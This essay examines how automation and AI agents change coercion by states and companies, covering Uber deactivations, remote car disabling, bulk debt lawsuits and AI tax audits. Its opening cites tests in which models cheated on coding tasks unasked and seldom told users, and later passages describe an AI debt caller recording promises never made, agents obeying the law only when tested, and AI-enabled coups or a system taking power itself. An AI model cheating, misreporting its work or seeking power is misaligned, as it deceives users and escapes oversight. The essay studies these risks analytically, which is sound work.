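Tests of the newest models measure whether they cheat without being asked to. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested agents working in teams. The same two Claude models never cheated, and the other five cheated 78% to 100% of the time when their teammate stayed silent.

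These results provide little evidence about obedience, but they matter for the dial experiment. A principal who gives such a model a goal may get cheating without asking for it, and may never find out. Models that cheated in the coding tasks gave the user a clear explanation of the problem only 27% of the time.

Models also seldom refuse military requests. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 8.1%. How often a model refused was unrelated to how well it followed the laws of war. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tested models on military law and rules, found refusal rates of at most 1.7%. It counts refusal as a failure, which makes sense when a soldier needs to know how to treat a detainee. Many of these requests are legitimate, so the low rates don't show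 that the models would obey an unlawful order.

More direct evidence shows that states can get models to help with harmful projects. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) found that most of the 17 models they tested would assist an authoritarian state's foreign propaganda at least some of the time. An institution can also make a model more obedient by telling it that it is a subordinate. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that models given a lower-status role complied more often with unsafe requests.

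### Whether delegating reduces blame

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether people escape punishment by delegating to a machine. In the experiment, 149 people at a German university solved logic puzzles, then each chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's pay. The delegate was another participant for 76 of them and, for the other 73, an algorithm designed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person affected could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

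Most people were generous, so even failure earned a small reward on average:

| Average reward after a bad outcome, in units | Own answers | Delegate's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate was a person | 7.29 | 8.26 |
| Delegate was a machine | 8.53 | 12.96 |

When things went wrong, people who had delegated to the machine earned an extra 4.4 units, or 44 cents, which was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Those who had delegated to a person earned one extra unit, which was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment.

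The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the gain from delegating was tested separately in each group. Whether a machine protects the delegator more than a person does depends on the difference between the two gains, which is about 3.5 units. The published p-values imply a p-value of about 0.2 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. Participants also didn't take advantage of the leniency, since the share who delegated to a machine (56%) was not significantly different from the share who delegated to a person (46%).

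Feier's participants judged honest mistakes. Leib, Koebis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*, studied deliberate selfishness, which is closer to the conduct of an official who knowingly orders something harsh. Participants could punish decision-makers who had acted selfishly after advice from an AI, advice from a person or no advice. They punished decision-makers less if an adviser had recommended selfishness than if there had been no adviser, but the punishment did not differ between AI and human advisers. Participants considered decision-makers more responsible when they had followed an AI than when they had followed a person.

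*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) similarly found that when a team did something morally wrong, people held a human member more responsible if the teammate was an AI rather than another person. So using a machine instead of a human subordinate doesn't reliably reduce the blame a person receives, and sometimes increases it.

People who supervise a machine may see their responsibility differently from the public. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an AI system, participants who could choose what to do thought they shared responsibility with the system and its developer. If supervisors feel only partly responsible for a decision, they may check it less carefully, even though the public would blame them for a mistake.

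### Deciding from a distance

Distance might make people harsher even when they make every decision themselves. In *Making Decisions From a Distance*, Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish asked volunteers to give medical advice to a woman who was secretly working for the researchers. Some met her in person and others spoke to her by video. One of her questions was whether to have a painless treatment that might need repeating or a very painful one that would almost certainly work.

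Video made no significant difference across the final sample of 46 people. But it did among those who scored lower on a scale of independence, whom the researchers therefore classed as defining themselves through their relationships. In that group, 44% recommended the painful treatment in person and 91% by video. The other participants mostly recommended it either way.

Each combination had only about a dozen people, so this result could easily be due to chance. Recommending a treatment that works better is not obviously callous, and the people on video said they had put more effort into considering her situation. In Greene's trolley experiments, described earlier, distance itself also had little effect.

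These findings don't rule out an effect in automated coercion, which can put much more distance between people than Lee and colleagues tested. A person on a video call can be seen and can answer back, but an official who approves a spreadsheet of 734 students sees only their names.

### Reluctance to use machines

People often don't want to hand these decisions to machines. According to Feier and colleagues, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found in 2018 that participants were strongly averse to letting an algorithm do a task that affected someone else's pay, but the two researchers could not establish why. Feier and colleagues did not find this aversion in their own experiment, perhaps because participants could see that the algorithm was as good as a person. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues with human and chatbot agents, 74% of principals said they would rather do the task themselves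 next time, including most of those who had cheated.

Another laboratory game came closer to real coercion because it involved penalties. Four players decided how much to pay into a shared fund, and a fifth fined anyone who held money back. The punishers were generally reluctant to leave the fine to an algorithm, but they were more willing when they had no say over its size. Players who had held back a lot preferred the algorithm when they didn't know how severe the fine would be. They rated human and automated fines as about equally fair, but considered a fine fairer when a human had chosen the milder option.

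That suggests officials will resist automation most where they have discretion to be lenient, and least where a rule already fixes the penalty, as with most traffic fines. But ministers and senior managers, rather than the officials who impose penalties, usually decide whether to automate, and they keep their own discretion when they do.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a program than in person, and in which groups facing a shared danger did better when programs acted for them. One possible reason is that people who must set a policy in advance think about what is reasonable in general instead of reacting to what someone just did. A benefits agency that had to write out and publish its rules for claiming debts might gain in the same way.

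### What cheating for cents can say about officials

Participants who lie about dice rolls know they are being dishonest and keep the money, whereas an official who orders a debt notice usually believes it is lawful and gains nothing personally. If the official feels no shame about the order, using a machine can't make the order easier to give by removing shame. The experiments therefore apply better to cases like Robodebt, where some officials had been warned that the method might be unlawful, than to speed cameras.

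Models may also be less likely to refuse an official than someone trying to cheat. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that most safety tests cover criminal harms, whereas a request for help with surveillance can look like ordinary programming or data analysis. An order to rank welfare recipients by likely overpayment looks just as ordinary, whether or not the ranking method is legal.

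Human refusal is probably also weaker in institutions than in these experiments. The people who refused to cheat were strangers working online who gave up a bonus of at most 50 cents in the dice experiment and $1 in the tax experiment, while an official who refuses may lose their job. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, which *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recounts, 26 of 40 volunteers obeyed instructions to give someone what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. A principal can also keep asking different people, and if each has a 42% chance of agreeing to cheat, there is an 80% chance that at least one of the first three will. Refusal is a stronger check when an order needs hundreds of people to cooperate at once, so removing this check could matter more for a government than for someone cheating on their taxes.

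The finding about vague goals probably applies best to real institutions, because they already give many orders as targets. The White House demanded 3,000 immigration arrests a day, and the Australian government counted on savings from Robodebt before anyone had established who owed money. But those targets went to organisations staffed by people, so they also show that leaders can avoid spelling out what they want without using a machine. A machine may leave better evidence, since a log can record who set the goal and when.

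Nobody seems to have tried a more direct experiment in which working benefits officials set up a debt-recovery tool, some by writing its rules and others by choosing a savings target. Researchers could then count how many of the resulting debts had no good evidence to support them.

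## Automated sanctions imposed by companies

A company keeps the money it collects, unlike an official who orders a debt notice. Most penalties that companies impose are too mild to count as coercion, since a customer barred from one shop can go to another. Such penalties become comparable to a state's sanctions when the person has a lot to lose, can't easily leave the company, and knows that courts or police will back it.

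A lawsuit over an unpaid credit card has all of these features, because a judge can order an employer to hand over part of the borrower's wages. A ride-hailing company can lock out a driver without going to a judge, but the driver may lose most of their income and still owe money on the car. Removing a website from search results is milder, though the owner can lose visitors, and a search engine that refuses to remove the site risks a lawsuit.

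| | Trigger | Sanction | Notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hail account | Failed photo check, suspect document or complaints | No more work through the app | Message in the app | To the company itself |
| Car bought on credit | Missed payment | The car won't start | Beeping, or none | Phone call to the lender |
| Search result | Software finds a suspected copy | The link disappears | Message to the site's owner, if Google can reach them | Counter-notice denying the claim |
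| Debt or eviction lawsuit | Overdue account | Court judgment, then loss of wages or home | Court papers | Answer in court |

### Drivers locked out of their apps

Uber calls the permanent closure of a driver's account "deactivation". If riders complain about someone's driving, Uber may check the complaint against sensor data from the driver's phone. Uber says in *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026) that it tells drivers the reason for a deactivation and that a person considers every appeal.

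Khafagy (2025), in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*, describes a survey of 341 deactivated drivers in New York. Among them, 70% of Uber drivers and 76% of Lyft drivers said they had received no prior notice. Of the 154 who had appealed to Uber, 95% were still locked out. But the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds, says it got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in a year, or 90% of the cases it opened.

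Both figures could be true. A rival drivers' group collected the survey responses, and drivers who had won their appeals had less reason to take part. Wishnia reports in *NYC App-Based Drivers* that the guild's cases include drivers who missed a vehicle inspection or lacked paperwork and were reinstated once they fixed the problem. Neither figure measures how often drivers falsely accused by a passenger get back to work.

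Uber says it permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025. There seem to be no comparable figures from before companies automated their checks, so it is unclear whether deactivations have increased. In *Uber deactivation blunder*, Knowles and Green (2026) cite city records showing that alleged document fraud accounted for just under 20% of deactivations in Chicago in 2024 and more than 41% in early 2026. The increase could reflect better detection, more forgery or a lower standard of proof.

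One of the Chicago drivers had submitted a genuine temporary licence. Support staff told her an AI system had flagged it, but Uber later said a person had reviewed it and wrongly judged it a fake. She lost about three months of work, and Uber restored her account only after a television station asked about it.

Uber accused several drivers of fraud and notified them of their deactivation without any personal contact (WageIndicator, *April 2023*). The company argued that its employees had checked the software's findings. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that these checks were not much more than "a purely symbolic act" and treated the decisions as fully automated (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). European data protection law restricts such decisions. Uber did not comply with the ruling, and that October it was told to pay the drivers €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day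 it failed to comply (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

### Cars that a lender can switch off

Some American lenders install starter interrupt devices in the cars of borrowers with poor credit, which lets the lenders stop the cars from starting. About 2 million vehicles had one by 2014, according to WGBH's *Your Car Won't Start. Did You Make the Loan Payment?* (2014).

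A device that remotely disables a car can greatly lower a lender's threshold for coercion. State laws generally make a lender wait until a payment is at least 30 days late before repossessing a car, according to Electronic Design's *Technology comes for the repo man*. With the device, a lender can disable the car when the borrower is one day late, according to CBS News' *Why the repo man can remotely shut off your car engine*.

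Many of the added cases are probably trivial. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Late Payment?* (2018) describes a North Carolina woman who had forgotten one payment and found, in 2013, that her car would not start when she wanted to go home from work. She had not known that the car had a device that could disable it. Orrick's *Starter Interrupters Expose Lenders to SCRA Risks* (2014) describes a case with weaker grounds, in which a creditor disabled a man's car while he was on a date, although he was current on his payments.

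Dealers reply that disabling a car is milder than towing it. Auto Dealer Today says a borrower can get a disabled car working again with a phone call, while a borrower whose car is towed probably has to wait until the next day and pay for the repossession and storage. This is a good argument when the borrower would otherwise have lost the car. But suppose that 100 borrowers are a few days late, and that 90 of them would have paid within the month. Disabling all 100 cars prevents at most ten repossessions, and the other 90 borrowers lose the use of cars they would have kept driving.

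Some borrowers have their cars both disabled and repossessed, because the device contains a GPS tracker that helps the lender find the car. Disabling a car can itself be dangerous. In 2012, a woman was driving in the express lane of a Las Vegas freeway when her steering wheel froze and her car shut off, apparently because her lender was trying to disable it (Weil, in *Auto Controllers*).

### Automated copyright notices

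Copyright owners use software to find pirated copies online and ask search engines to remove the links. Google's search service received fewer than 100 such requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*. Piracy can't have grown more than three-million-fold in five years, so nearly all of the increase reflects more enforcement. The notices are far milder than lawsuits, but few can have replaced one, because copyright owners could never have filed hundreds of millions of lawsuits.

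The main study of the accuracy of takedown requests is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016). It examined about 1,800 of the 108 million requests that Google Search received in six months of 2013. About 4% were fundamentally flawed, and 28% were questionable, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. Google granted 97.5% of requests on average. Even if all the requests it refused were questionable, it still granted about nine in ten of the questionable ones.

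The software did not necessarily make the average notice worse. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that people who send notices by hand make even more mistakes, but that automation produces too many notices for anyone to review properly. Automated notices tend to misidentify the work, while notices from small copyright owners more often make a weak legal claim, according to Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*.

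The 28% figure is old and doesn't describe the whole internet. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the sample came from a database made up mostly of notices sent to Google.

### Debt and eviction lawsuits in bulk

Debt buyers purchase old debts from banks and other lenders, then sue the borrowers. If a borrower doesn't respond, the court can give the debt buyer a default judgment without a hearing. Software makes these lawsuits cheaper to prepare. In a dozen American states and territories, lawsuits by sellers and creditors, most of them over debt, rose from about 86,000 in 2022 to more than 234,000 in 2025, according to preliminary figures in the National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025*. The debt buyer LVNV Funding filed nearly five times as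 many cases in 2025 as in 2019 in the four states with data, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026).

David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, told The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026) that technology lets debt buyers analyse large batches of accounts cheaply, so they can now profit from suing over smaller balances. His explanation matches the decision rule. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) reports that the National Center for State Courts has suggested AI is partly responsible for the increase in debt lawsuits, noting that other kinds of civil lawsuit did not increase as much. But record household debt could also explain the difference, since other kinds of lawsuit depend less on it. Nobody seems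 to have separated the two causes. Evidence that the typical claim had become smaller would support Engstrom's explanation.

Eviction filing fees offer better evidence that cost matters, though they involve no software. *The Racially Disparate Influence of Filing Fees on Eviction Rates* found that where the fee is $76 higher, landlords' filing rate is 1.71 percentage points lower and the rate of eviction judgments is 0.49 points lower. These figures suggest that only about three in ten of the extra filings associated with a lower fee lead to a judgment. Many landlords file repeatedly against the same tenant to collect rent, and lower fees make this more common. Eviction Lab (2020) estimated that each filing costs a typical renter household about $180 in fines and fees.

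Software could also increase evictions by saving landlords paperwork. EasyEviction's *Property Management Portal* lets them import a list of tenants and create evictions in bulk, and Maryland Courts advise landlords who file many complaints at once to consider bulk electronic filing. No one appears to have measured the effect of such tools on the number of evictions.

Courts are supposed to reject weak cases, but they often have little time to find them. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted a default judgment:

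- 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over.
- 10% should have ended in a smaller judgment.
- 32% contained errors that the debt buyer should have corrected first.

Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, though the average file has about 55 pages. Only 6% of people sued for debt in Los Angeles respond, so usually nobody else points out mistakes. The court handles as many as 30,000 requests a year, which would mean about 1,200 judgments that it should have refused. The audit has no comparison from before bulk filing, so it can't show whether software made the cases weaker, but it does show that the court would miss many weak cases if software added them.

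AI can also make checking faster. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review cases with or without an AI assistant that quoted the relevant passages. Students with the assistant were about 26% faster, and their accuracy in judging the legal requirements was 5 percentage points higher.

### AI debt callers in China

A company can also have a machine call a borrower to try to collect a debt without going to court. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a large Chinese online lender that used both AI and human callers. Borrowers easily recognised the AI's voice as synthetic. It followed a script, asked for a promise to pay and warned of late fees, a damaged credit record and, sometimes, calls to family or colleagues.

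The researchers used two experiments. In the first, the lender randomly assigned some borrowers to human callers from the start and others to AI for four days, after which people took over. The second was a natural experiment that compared borrowers who owed just below and just above 300 yuan (about $42). Debts of 300 yuan or less nearly always stayed with the AI, while people took over slightly larger debts by the sixth day.

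| How much less borrowers repaid, as a share of the overdue amount | AI for four days, then people | AI throughout, debts near 300 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 (first calls) | 9 points | 4 points |
| Day 30 | 0.8 points | 9 points |
| Day 360 | 0.7 points | 5 points |

In the randomised experiment, the gap peaked at 12 percentage points on day 5, just before people took over from the AI, and never fully closed. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. Less effective human callers did no such lasting harm, but even they collected much more than the AI, so a human caller as ineffective as the AI might have done the same harm.

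Broken promises explain part of the gap. In the first conversation, borrowers were 21 points less likely to promise the AI that they would pay than to promise a person. Those who did promise the AI were 20 points less likely to pay by the end of the day than those who had promised a person. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obligation to a machine and less embarrassment about breaking a promise to it. The AI sometimes recorded a promise that the borrower had not made, but a rough correction for this removes only about 3 of the 20 points. Borrowers also chose whether to promise, so those who promised the AI may have differed in other ways from those who promised a person.

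Human callers had other advantages. They called more often and, until the lender changed its policy in April 2022, were much more likely to call the borrower's family or colleagues in the first few days. After that change, the AI still did worse, but by a smaller margin.

In the decision rule, the AI lowers c, the cost of acting, but also p, the chance that the borrower pays. After the researchers subtracted callers' salaries, the AI performed about as well as human callers on small debts but still slightly worse on larger ones. Weak coercion can also be persistent. The AI kept calling people with small debts almost twice a day for a year, long after human callers had mostly given up on slightly larger debts.

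These callers date from 2021 and 2022. Newer ones may sound human, but that might not be enough. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to concede too much compared with human negotiators. But a machine needs to be persuasive only when the borrower can choose not to pay. Disabling a car or deducting wages under a court order works just as well when the borrower feels no obligation to pay.

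### What restrains companies

A company that punishes the wrong people can lose them to a competitor, a risk that a tax office rarely faces. Lyft told Khafagy that unnecessary deactivations hurt its business, which is plausible because it needs drivers. The Chinese lender likewise lost later payments from borrowers its AI had called. These losses increase *a*, the term in the decision rule for damage to relationships and reputation.

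This restraint is much weaker when the target was never a customer. Borrowers don't choose the debt buyer that sues them, and a film studio loses no sales when its software flags the wrong website. Drivers are better protected, but only if they can work for another app. Driving was the main source of income for 95% of respondents in the New York survey.

Companies also face less scrutiny than governments. Robodebt led to a public inquiry, whereas the Chicago driver needed a television station to take up her case. Some of the laboratory experiments found that people may blame a manager for a machine's mistake, but they can do so only if they hear about it. Uber, Lyft and DoorDash require drivers to take most disputes to private arbitration, though many agreements let them opt out within 30 days, according to Terms.Law's *Rideshare Deactivation*. A driver who wins in arbitration may get their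 account back, but the result usually doesn't bind the company in anyone else's case, much as the Robodebt tribunal rulings helped only the people who had appealed.

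## What capable AI agents change in governments and companies

Most of the machines described so far do a single job. A camera detects speeding, a starter interrupt device stops a car from starting, and Robodebt's software applied one formula to everybody's tax records. People had to do the rest, such as gathering more evidence and reading objections, and where an agency had too few people, nobody did it. AI agents can now do much of this work. These are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and writing or acting on their own.

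### One tax case from suspicion to appeal

Suppose a tax agency suspects that a café owner has left cash sales off her return. The right-hand column below is an estimate, because nobody seems to have published a test of AI agents doing complete tax audits.

| Step | Before agents | What an agent can do in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out her return | Scoring software | The same |
| Collect bank statements and invoices and compare them with the return | Examiner | Nearly all of it |
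| Decide whether unexplained deposits were sales | Examiner | Draft a conclusion, less reliably |
| Write the notice | Examiner or template | All of it |
| Read and answer her objections | Examiner | Most of it, but it may misjudge her honesty |
| Approve the tax and penalty | Supervisor | Could do it, but then there is no human review |
| Take the money | Software for a bank account, officers for property | The bank account only |
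| Decide her appeal | Appeals officer, then a judge | Summarise the file and draft a decision |

The main evidence on how long a job agents can manage comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models complete about half of tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Each step in the café case takes much less than 27 hours, and the agency can hand over one step at a time to agents.

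But METR's tasks are mostly software problems, and a tax agency needs to be right far more than half the time. Performance in real workplaces also seems to be worse. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete, extrapolated from benchmarks, with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' figures describe research work, which is messier than comparing invoices, so the gap for a tax office may be smaller.

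Agents are weaker when a task has no checkable answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, though the newest models had improved to "borderline above the bar". In the café case, an agent can check whether the deposits match the invoices, but it is harder to judge whether to believe the owner when she says that $8,000 was a loan from her brother. If the agent gets this wrong, the agency may find out only if she appeals.

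### What the case costs

Suppose an examiner costs the agency $60 an hour and spends 20 hours on a case like this, including an hour reviewing the file before the notice goes out. An AI agent can do the other 19 hours of work for $20 of computing. The agency has 100 examiners, who each work 1,500 hours a year. One person in 20 appeals, and the appeals office can decide 750 appeals a year.

| | Examiners only | Agent and one-hour review | Agent and five-minute review |
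|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per case | $1,200 | $80 | $25 |
| Cases the staff can handle in a year | 7,500 | 150,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Appeals in a year | 375 | 7,500 | 90,000 |

In the decision rule, the cost of pursuing a case, *c*, falls from $1,200 to $80 with a one-hour review. A weak and trivial case, with a 40% chance of recovering $300, is worth $120 on average, so the agency would have ignored it before but would pursue it now.

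The review now accounts for $60 of the $80 cost, so anyone who wants to save more money will look there first. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department has already cited staff cuts as a reason human checks on AI can't continue. Human review could therefore shrink from an hour to five minutes without anyone deciding it was unnecessary.

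Appeals are the next limit. With a one-hour review, the appeals office receives ten years' work every year. The effect of that backlog depends on when the owner has to pay. If the agency can't collect until the appeal is decided, owners can delay payment for a long time by appealing, so more of them will appeal and the agency will have to bring fewer cases. If the owner must pay first, the agency already has the money and the delay harms only her. Fresno paused its water penalties when complaints piled up, while Michigan kept running its fraud software despite a backlog of appeals.

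Sanctions that need physical force are still limited by the number of officers. If a pair of officers can carry out four evictions a day, they will complete about 1,000 a year however many orders a court issues. So AI agents will probably increase coercion most where the sanction only requires a database entry, such as a bank levy, a stopped benefit or a closed driver account.

Fresno and Robodebt support part of this example. In both, institutions acted on far more cases once each one took little staff time, and Robodebt's added cases were weaker. The prices are invented, and the example extrapolates by assuming that an AI agent could examine a café's accounts well enough for an agency to rely on its findings.

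### Agents at the IRS and other agencies

Real agencies are still well short of the second column. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 uses of AI in mid-2025, most still in development, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the IRS's list of its AI uses was incomplete and that staff cuts had left it without enough skilled people to support the tools.

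The IRS gave its first AI agents to its lawyers, its appeals office and the Taxpayer Advocate, which helps people in disputes with the IRS. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) says they search and summarise cases. Two of those offices handle taxpayers' complaints and appeals, so the agents may ease the limit in the example above before they add any new cases. FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026) describes a newer pilot that is closer to enforcement, in which a tool helps staff with "rote" tasks after the IRS has flagged a possible fraud.

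Older, simpler automation at the IRS already takes people's money. During the government shutdown in late 2025, the IRS sent home many of its enforcement staff but kept issuing automated liens, which are legal claims on property, and levies, which seize it (Bloomberg Government's *IRS Modernizes Collection*). Most of the collection staff stayed at work, so the software was not running alone.

It isn't clear that any of this has expanded coercion. The IRS lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025 and nearly a third of its audit staff, according to Money (2026), and Bloomberg Government expects fewer audits. Greenback Tax Services' *IRS AI Agents Drive 12% Enforcement Revenue Surge With 25% Fewer Staff* attributes a rise in revenue in the first five months of the 2026 fiscal year to agents. The IRS's chief executive also credited technology, but most of the agency's AI tools were unfinished the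 previous summer, and revenue collected in one year often comes from cases opened in earlier years. So far the agents look more like a partial replacement for staff who have left.

*Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that bank regulators, including Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, are also building agents because they struggle to hire. Banks have lawyers, and increasingly agents of their own, so they are more likely to contest a weak case than welfare recipients were under Robodebt.

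### Officials and soldiers who refused

Cheaper casework mostly lowers *c*. Agents could also lower *q*, the difficulty of getting people to carry out an order. That difficulty has sometimes stopped a government from acting.

In September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's White House counsel, gave IRS commissioner Johnnie Walters a list of the president's political opponents and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in a safe and gave it to congressional investigators the following year.

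Refusing to carry out an order doesn't stop it when the government can easily find someone else to do it. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. Other officers led the troops in, soldiers killed at least several hundred people, and a court martial sent Xu to prison.

An order is harder to carry out when it needs many people. If ten people must cooperate and each has a 10% chance of refusing or telling a journalist, there is a 65% chance that at least one will, assuming they decide independently. If an agent does nine of the ten jobs and never refuses, the chance falls to 10%. The assumption that an agent never refuses is too strong, but the models in the dice experiments by Köbis and colleagues obeyed dishonest requests much more often than people did.

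### Coups with few human helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to coups, the most extreme case. Even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. If AI systems could do this work better than the best human experts, a very small group could seize power without persuading many others. The plotters might replace officials with AI that obeys only them, build secret loyalties into systems that other people use, or keep the most powerful models to themselves. According to the report, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI companies, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

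One objection is that armies would first have to give machines control of a great deal of force. That would probably take years and be hard to hide, so legislators and officers would have time to object. Haiti's explosive drones still need pilots, and people approved the targets in Gaza and Iran. The objection is weaker if a government introduces the machines during a war, when few people want to slow it down.

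A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* raised a different problem. Someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system might take the power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would leave everyone else even worse off.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI takes over more of these roles, governments have less reason to give citizens what they want, even if each replacement looked like a sensible way to save money. In this account, nobody has to plot to take power, and the change could happen without a sudden breakthrough or any AI system that is hostile to humans. In the decision rule, the political cost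 to a government of coercing its citizens, *a*, would be smaller if they could no longer strike or withhold taxes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A pause, a war or a chip shortage could interrupt it, although there is little sign of that in AI's progress in 2026. A more serious objection is that people can have political power without being economically useful. Pensioners pay relatively little income tax and don't fight, but democracies spend a lot on them because they vote. Kulveit's side could reply that votes matter only while officials and soldiers respect the result, which again depends on whether they can still refuse an order to ignore it.

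Little of the evidence from earlier systems tests either paper's claims. Those systems left enough people in place for refusal to remain a check, but the officials and soldiers who remained mostly went along. Lawyers warned against Robodebt's use of averaging, but the government still issued the debts. So there is good evidence that human refusal often fails, but much less about how much worse things would get without it.

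### Agents that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that developers design agents to refuse to act illegally, even when the person instructing them orders it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say that a government should verify that agents will refuse before it gives them any of its power. If Dean had sent his list to such an agent, it should have refused as Walters did.

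AI agents are hard to bind by law because laws impose duties on people, and agents are not people. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, concedes that telling an AI to follow the law is at present a bit like telling a cow to. O'Keefe proposes giving agents legal duties without the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks this could work in law, since Spain already recognises some entities that are not full legal persons. Hernandez Delgado is more doubtful about the engineering, because an agent might obey the law during tests and break it when nobody is checking.

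Even a reliable agent would need to know what the law is. The Australian government had an in-house legal opinion defending Robodebt. An agent that accepted the opinion would have sent out the debt notices. To refuse, it would have had to overrule the department's lawyers before any court had. I think refusing would have been better in that case, but a government could hardly run its agencies if a machine could stop work over every disputed legal question.

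As a compromise, the agent could pause the action and send the question to a court or an independent lawyer. That would have helped in the Robodebt case but not in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the highest administrative court had upheld the harsh rule.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 an AI company and the US defence department went to court after failing to agree on what the military could use an AI model for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Its terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion:

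- In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. It refused two days later.
- On 3 March he declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk.
- On 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

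The Pentagon wanted to use the models for every lawful purpose and said that keeping Claude in its systems endangered national security. A reasonable argument for allowing every lawful use is that Congress and the courts are supposed to decide what the military may do, and a commander can't easily plan around a supplier's rules. Anthropic wanted assurances on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and argued in court that its designation as a supply chain risk was arbitrary and unconstitutional, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

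The department had used two separate legal powers, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled against the measures taken under one power (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her order lets the department stop buying Claude but not punish Anthropic across the government and among military contractors (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other power (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

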